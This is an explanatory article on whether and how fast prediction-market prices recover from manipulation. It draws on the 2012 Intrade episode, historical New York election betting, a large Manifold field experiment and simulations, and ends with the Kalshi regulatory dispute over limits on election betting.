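A trader who pushes a price away from its true value offers other traders a good bet, so many economists expect them to push it back. There is good evidence that this often happens within hours or even minutes. But in small markets, part of the effect of a single push can last for months, and on Intrade, Trader B kept a price in place for an evening by continuing to spend money on it.

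### Why manipulation might make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that manipulators can improve a market's forecasts. In their mathematical model, one trader wants to make money but also wants the price to be close to a target. The other traders know that this trader may be present but don't know the target.

Suppose Romney's true chance is 20 percent and the manipulator has pushed his price up to 30. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell contracts worth $2.00 on average for $3.00. The potential profit gives traders a reason to research the election and bring more money to the market. Their trades then push the price back toward 20, and their research also helps them correct mistakes the manipulator didn't cause.

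If other traders expect a manipulator to push the price up by a certain amount, they allow for it and the push has no effect. The price is affected only if the manipulator's target price is higher or lower than they expected. Hanson and Oprea found that more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because traders can then profit more from being well informed.

Hanson explained in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias, that a manipulator's purchase does raise the price if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But he argued that the possibility of manipulation attracts informed traders, and that over many occasions their presence more than makes up for the damage. One distorted price, such as Romney's in 2012, therefore doesn't refute his theory, but the theory also gives little reason to trust the price on any particular evening.

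A critic in the comments on Overcoming Bias quoted the paper's assumptions that there are no transaction costs, that nobody's budget is limited, and that everyone knows how badly the manipulator wants to move the price. None of these held on Intrade. Traders had limited cash, and new money took days to arrive. *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* pointed out that anyone who wired in money to bet against a manipulator had to hope the distorted price would last until the money arrived. Nobody knew how much Trader B was prepared to lose.

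Trader B's $6.9 million went to the people on the other side of the bets. In theory, the hope of similar winnings should have drawn informed traders to Intrade's next election market, but the exchange stopped trading four months after the 2012 election.

### Attacks that faded quickly

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, collected evidence from three markets. In the most dramatic case, on Intrade's forerunner TradeSports, a single trader's sales on 15 October 2004 took George W. Bush's price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the price was no longer measurably below its earlier level. An attack the month before had lowered Bush's price by 13 points in 14 minutes, and the price took about another 45 minutes to recover.

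Even so, Rhode and Strumpf were reluctant to call the attacks failures. A trader who wanted publicity needed the price to move only long enough for reporters to notice. The October sales involved about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

Their second market was in New York, where brokers and party officials bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944. Rhode and Strumpf gathered 3,701 betting odds from newspapers and 46 published accusations of trickery. Twenty-seven of the accusations concerned sham bets or offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted, and these had little effect on the odds. The other 19 alleged that people placed real bets to move the price. When the accused were Republicans in a presidential race, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 points and recovered the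 next day. When the accused were Democrats, his price rose by about 12 points and fell back sharply on the second day after the alleged attack.

Prices recovered more slowly when Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor. Five days after an alleged Democratic attack, the Democrat's price was still above its earlier range. However, a newspaper's accusation does not prove manipulation, and real news may have caused some of these movements.

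To avoid this problem, one of the two economists manipulated a market. During the 2000 presidential campaign he made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange that limited each person's stake to $500. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones stock index to choose which party to back, so the trades contained no information about the election. They totaled $3,116, about 2 percent of all trading in the market.

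On average, the trades moved prices by about 4 percent within half an hour. Half of this effect disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. Iowa ran two linked markets, one on who would get the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. Trades in only one market hardly moved the price in the other, which suggests that other traders did not mistake them for news. The effect lasted about a day when the trades were in both markets, as those of someone with inside knowledge might be.

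Intrade had similar episodes before 2012. Rothschild and Wolfers (2008), in *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook*, complained that Intrade's prices did not reflect Barack Obama's clear gain from the first presidential debate that year. *Massive Position On Intrade Presidential Betting Markets Causes Wild Swing*, in International Business Times, mentions an investor who tried to push up John McCain's price in 2008. The economist Alex Tabarrok saw the McCain buying as support for Hanson and Oprea because it offered informed investors a "free lunch". But as the complaint by Rothschild and Wolfers illustrates, a distortion can mislead people at an important moment even if it later disappears.

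The clearest example of quick correction on Intrade came two weeks before the 2012 vote, on the morning after the last debate. According to Wei's *Trying to game Intrade*, a single investor spent about $17,800 and raised Romney's price from 40 to 48, but it fell to 41 within six minutes. Wolfers, quoted in International Business Times, thought the buyer might have made a typing error. If it was manipulation, he estimated that it cost $1,250, which he thought a campaign would have done better to spend on getting supporters to the polls. The $17,800 would have bought roughly 4,000 contracts, so his estimate implies that the buyer overpaid by about 30 cents on each.

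A typing error seems less likely if the buying was repeated. In the MetaFilter post *Put your money where your mouth is*, RolandOfEld (2012) quoted a press report that apparently one trader had bought large numbers of Romney contracts several times on that Tuesday and early Wednesday.

Sethi thought observers were generally too quick to allege manipulation. The day after the election, he cited a Romney spike from "a few days ago" as an example that probably had another explanation. He may have meant a different spike from the one discussed here, which happened two weeks before he wrote.

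Intrade's traders also reacted quickly on election night, but only after Trader B stopped. The October buyer spent $17,800 and left, while Trader B kept spending for 90 minutes. Most of the evidence for quick correction comes from brief manipulation attempts, so it does not show how traders respond when someone keeps spending.

### An experiment on 817 markets

Eleven trades are too few to detect a small but lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website with about 10,000 active users and thousands of markets on politics, technology, sport and other subjects. Users traded in Mana, a currency they could not turn back into dollars but could donate to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar. An algorithm sets Manifold's prices, raising them as people buy.

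Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They made one bet in each market in the first two groups, to raise the price by 5 points in the first group and lower it by 5 points in the second. They left the third group alone. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. If other traders had fully corrected the bets, the initial 10-point gap between the first two groups would have closed.

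| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the effect therefore remained after two months. The last figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, where a bet could no longer affect the price. Without them the gap was 5.9 points.

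Rasooly and Rozzi offer two reasons why traders might only partly correct a manipulated price. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk, which limits how much each will bet against a price they think is wrong. Second, they learn from the price. Someone who thinks an event has a 20 percent chance may see a price of 30, suspect that others know something, and revise their estimate to 25, which gives them less reason to sell. In a simulation with 11 traders who held widely different opinions, a 5-point push to the price faded by only about 40 percent even without such learning. When traders adopted the market price as their belief, the push did not fade at all.

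The experiment fits this explanation fairly well. After a week, traders had undone 33 percent of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17 percent in markets with fewer. Markets with more trading in the previous 24 hours also recovered faster. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, traders had undone 47 percent, compared with 23 percent in other markets. This suggests that an outside estimate makes people less likely to trust a distorted price, though the difference could be due to chance. Intrade's traders also had an outside estimate, Betfair's price, but the gap between the two exchanges lasted for months.

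Play money does not seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with 4-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. On each of the next six days, prices were still higher on average in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. The correction seemed faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

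The bigger problem in applying the experiment to Intrade is that its markets were much smaller. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any Mana market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. The average market had 27 traders at the time of their bet, while Intrade's election market had 6,300 accounts over two years. Since the busier Manifold markets recovered faster, a single small push in a presidential market would probably fade sooner. But Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market, and they think a real manipulator could do more by betting repeatedly.

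### How much money a manipulator needs

Laboratory experiments suggest that whether other traders correct a manipulated price depends on how much money the manipulator has and whether losing it matters to them. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus for a higher median price. The other traders knew that this group would try to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation was ineffective.

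Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave the manipulator much better chances. Eight traders each received a hint, correct two times out of three, about whether a contract would pay 100 or nothing. Observers watched the trading and invested based on the outcome they expected. Most rounds of one session also included a manipulator, who knew the outcome and had a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the observers invested wrongly, so trading losses did not reduce it.

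Deck and colleagues compared the average price in each round with the best estimate possible from all eight hints. The correlations were 0.69 and 0.59 in the two sessions without manipulators, but 0.02 in the session with them, where observers could learn practically nothing from the price. Because there was only one session of each kind, the result may partly reflect who took part. Still, a manipulator who doesn't care about trading losses resembles a political donor who treats the money as a campaign expense.

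Deck and colleagues found that the offers waiting in the order book remained informative because the manipulators mainly affected completed trades. On Intrade, Trader B traded mainly through such waiting offers, so the order book itself was misleading about Romney's chances.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation to estimate how much money a manipulator needs to distort the price. The simulated election market had 100 well-informed traders and one very rich trader, or whale, who always believed that one candidate's chances were 10 points better than they were. The whale needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error, or about 67 times as much as the average for the other traders.

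They also derived a simple formula for the price once it has settled:

error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation

A trader with 40 percent of the money who overvalues a candidate by 10 points raises the price by 4 points. The distortion lasted longer when other traders were slow to change their minds. Moderate copying of the market price made little difference to the recovery, but very strong copying slowed it and made the price swing back and forth.

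The formula does not describe election night well. Betfair's bettors gave Romney about a 7 percent chance while Trader B was bidding 30. If Trader B also valued the contract at 30, the formula implies that Trader B needed all the money in the market to hold the price there. Trader B had supplied only a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks. A likely reason is that the simulated traders can respond to every new price, whereas many of Intrade's traders had already committed their cash and could not add more within a few hours.

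The simulation also leaves out political motives and any effect of the price on voters. Smart and colleagues thank Sethi for early discussions, but their results come from the simulation, not from Intrade's records.

### The dispute over Kalshi and limits on betting

In November 2023 the exchange Kalshi sued the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, for permission to offer contracts on American elections. In 2024 the CFTC cited Sethi's work as evidence that such markets can be manipulated. Sethi replied that competition between transparent exchanges would protect the public better than a ban.

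A federal judge ruled for Kalshi in September 2024, and about a month before the election an appeals court let it offer the contracts while the CFTC appealed. The CFTC moved to drop the appeal in 2025. Smart and colleagues report that within days of the appeals court's decision, Kalshi advertised that individuals could trade up to $7 million per contract, and companies and investment firms up to $100 million. Iowa's limit had been $500. Smart and colleagues recommend limiting the size of trades in election markets where authorities can enforce the limits.

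A limit would have made Trader B's strategy much harder to carry out from one account. But Théo used several accounts on Polymarket in 2024, and a manipulator could do the same unless the exchange checked identities. A limit would also apply to anyone who wanted to bet heavily against the manipulator.

The 2012 election partly supports Sethi's alternative. Competition let observers see that something was wrong, because Betfair's price was very different, but it did not correct Intrade's price. Transparency was weaker, because nobody outside Intrade could tell at the time that so many of the orders came from one account.

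Sethi's argument also implies that a price is worth manipulating only if people trust it. A losing campaign can claim on television that it is winning, but Sethi observed in his 2012 post that this works less well when everyone can see the candidate's price collapsing on Intrade. The campaign therefore has a reason to prop up the price, and the reason is stronger when the market has a better record. If manipulation became common enough that people stopped believing the price, campaigns would no longer have this reason, but the market would also lose much of its value to the public.

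The paradox matters for markets on smaller contests, such as individual House and Senate races in the 2026 midterms. These markets usually attract less money than those on a presidential race, so the same sum buys a larger share of the market. In New York a century ago, people bet about 39 percent as much in years with only a governor's race as in presidential years. The Manifold experiment suggests that other traders would be slower to correct a distorted price in a thin market. But fewer people follow the price of a single House seat, so a manipulator has less to gain by moving it.
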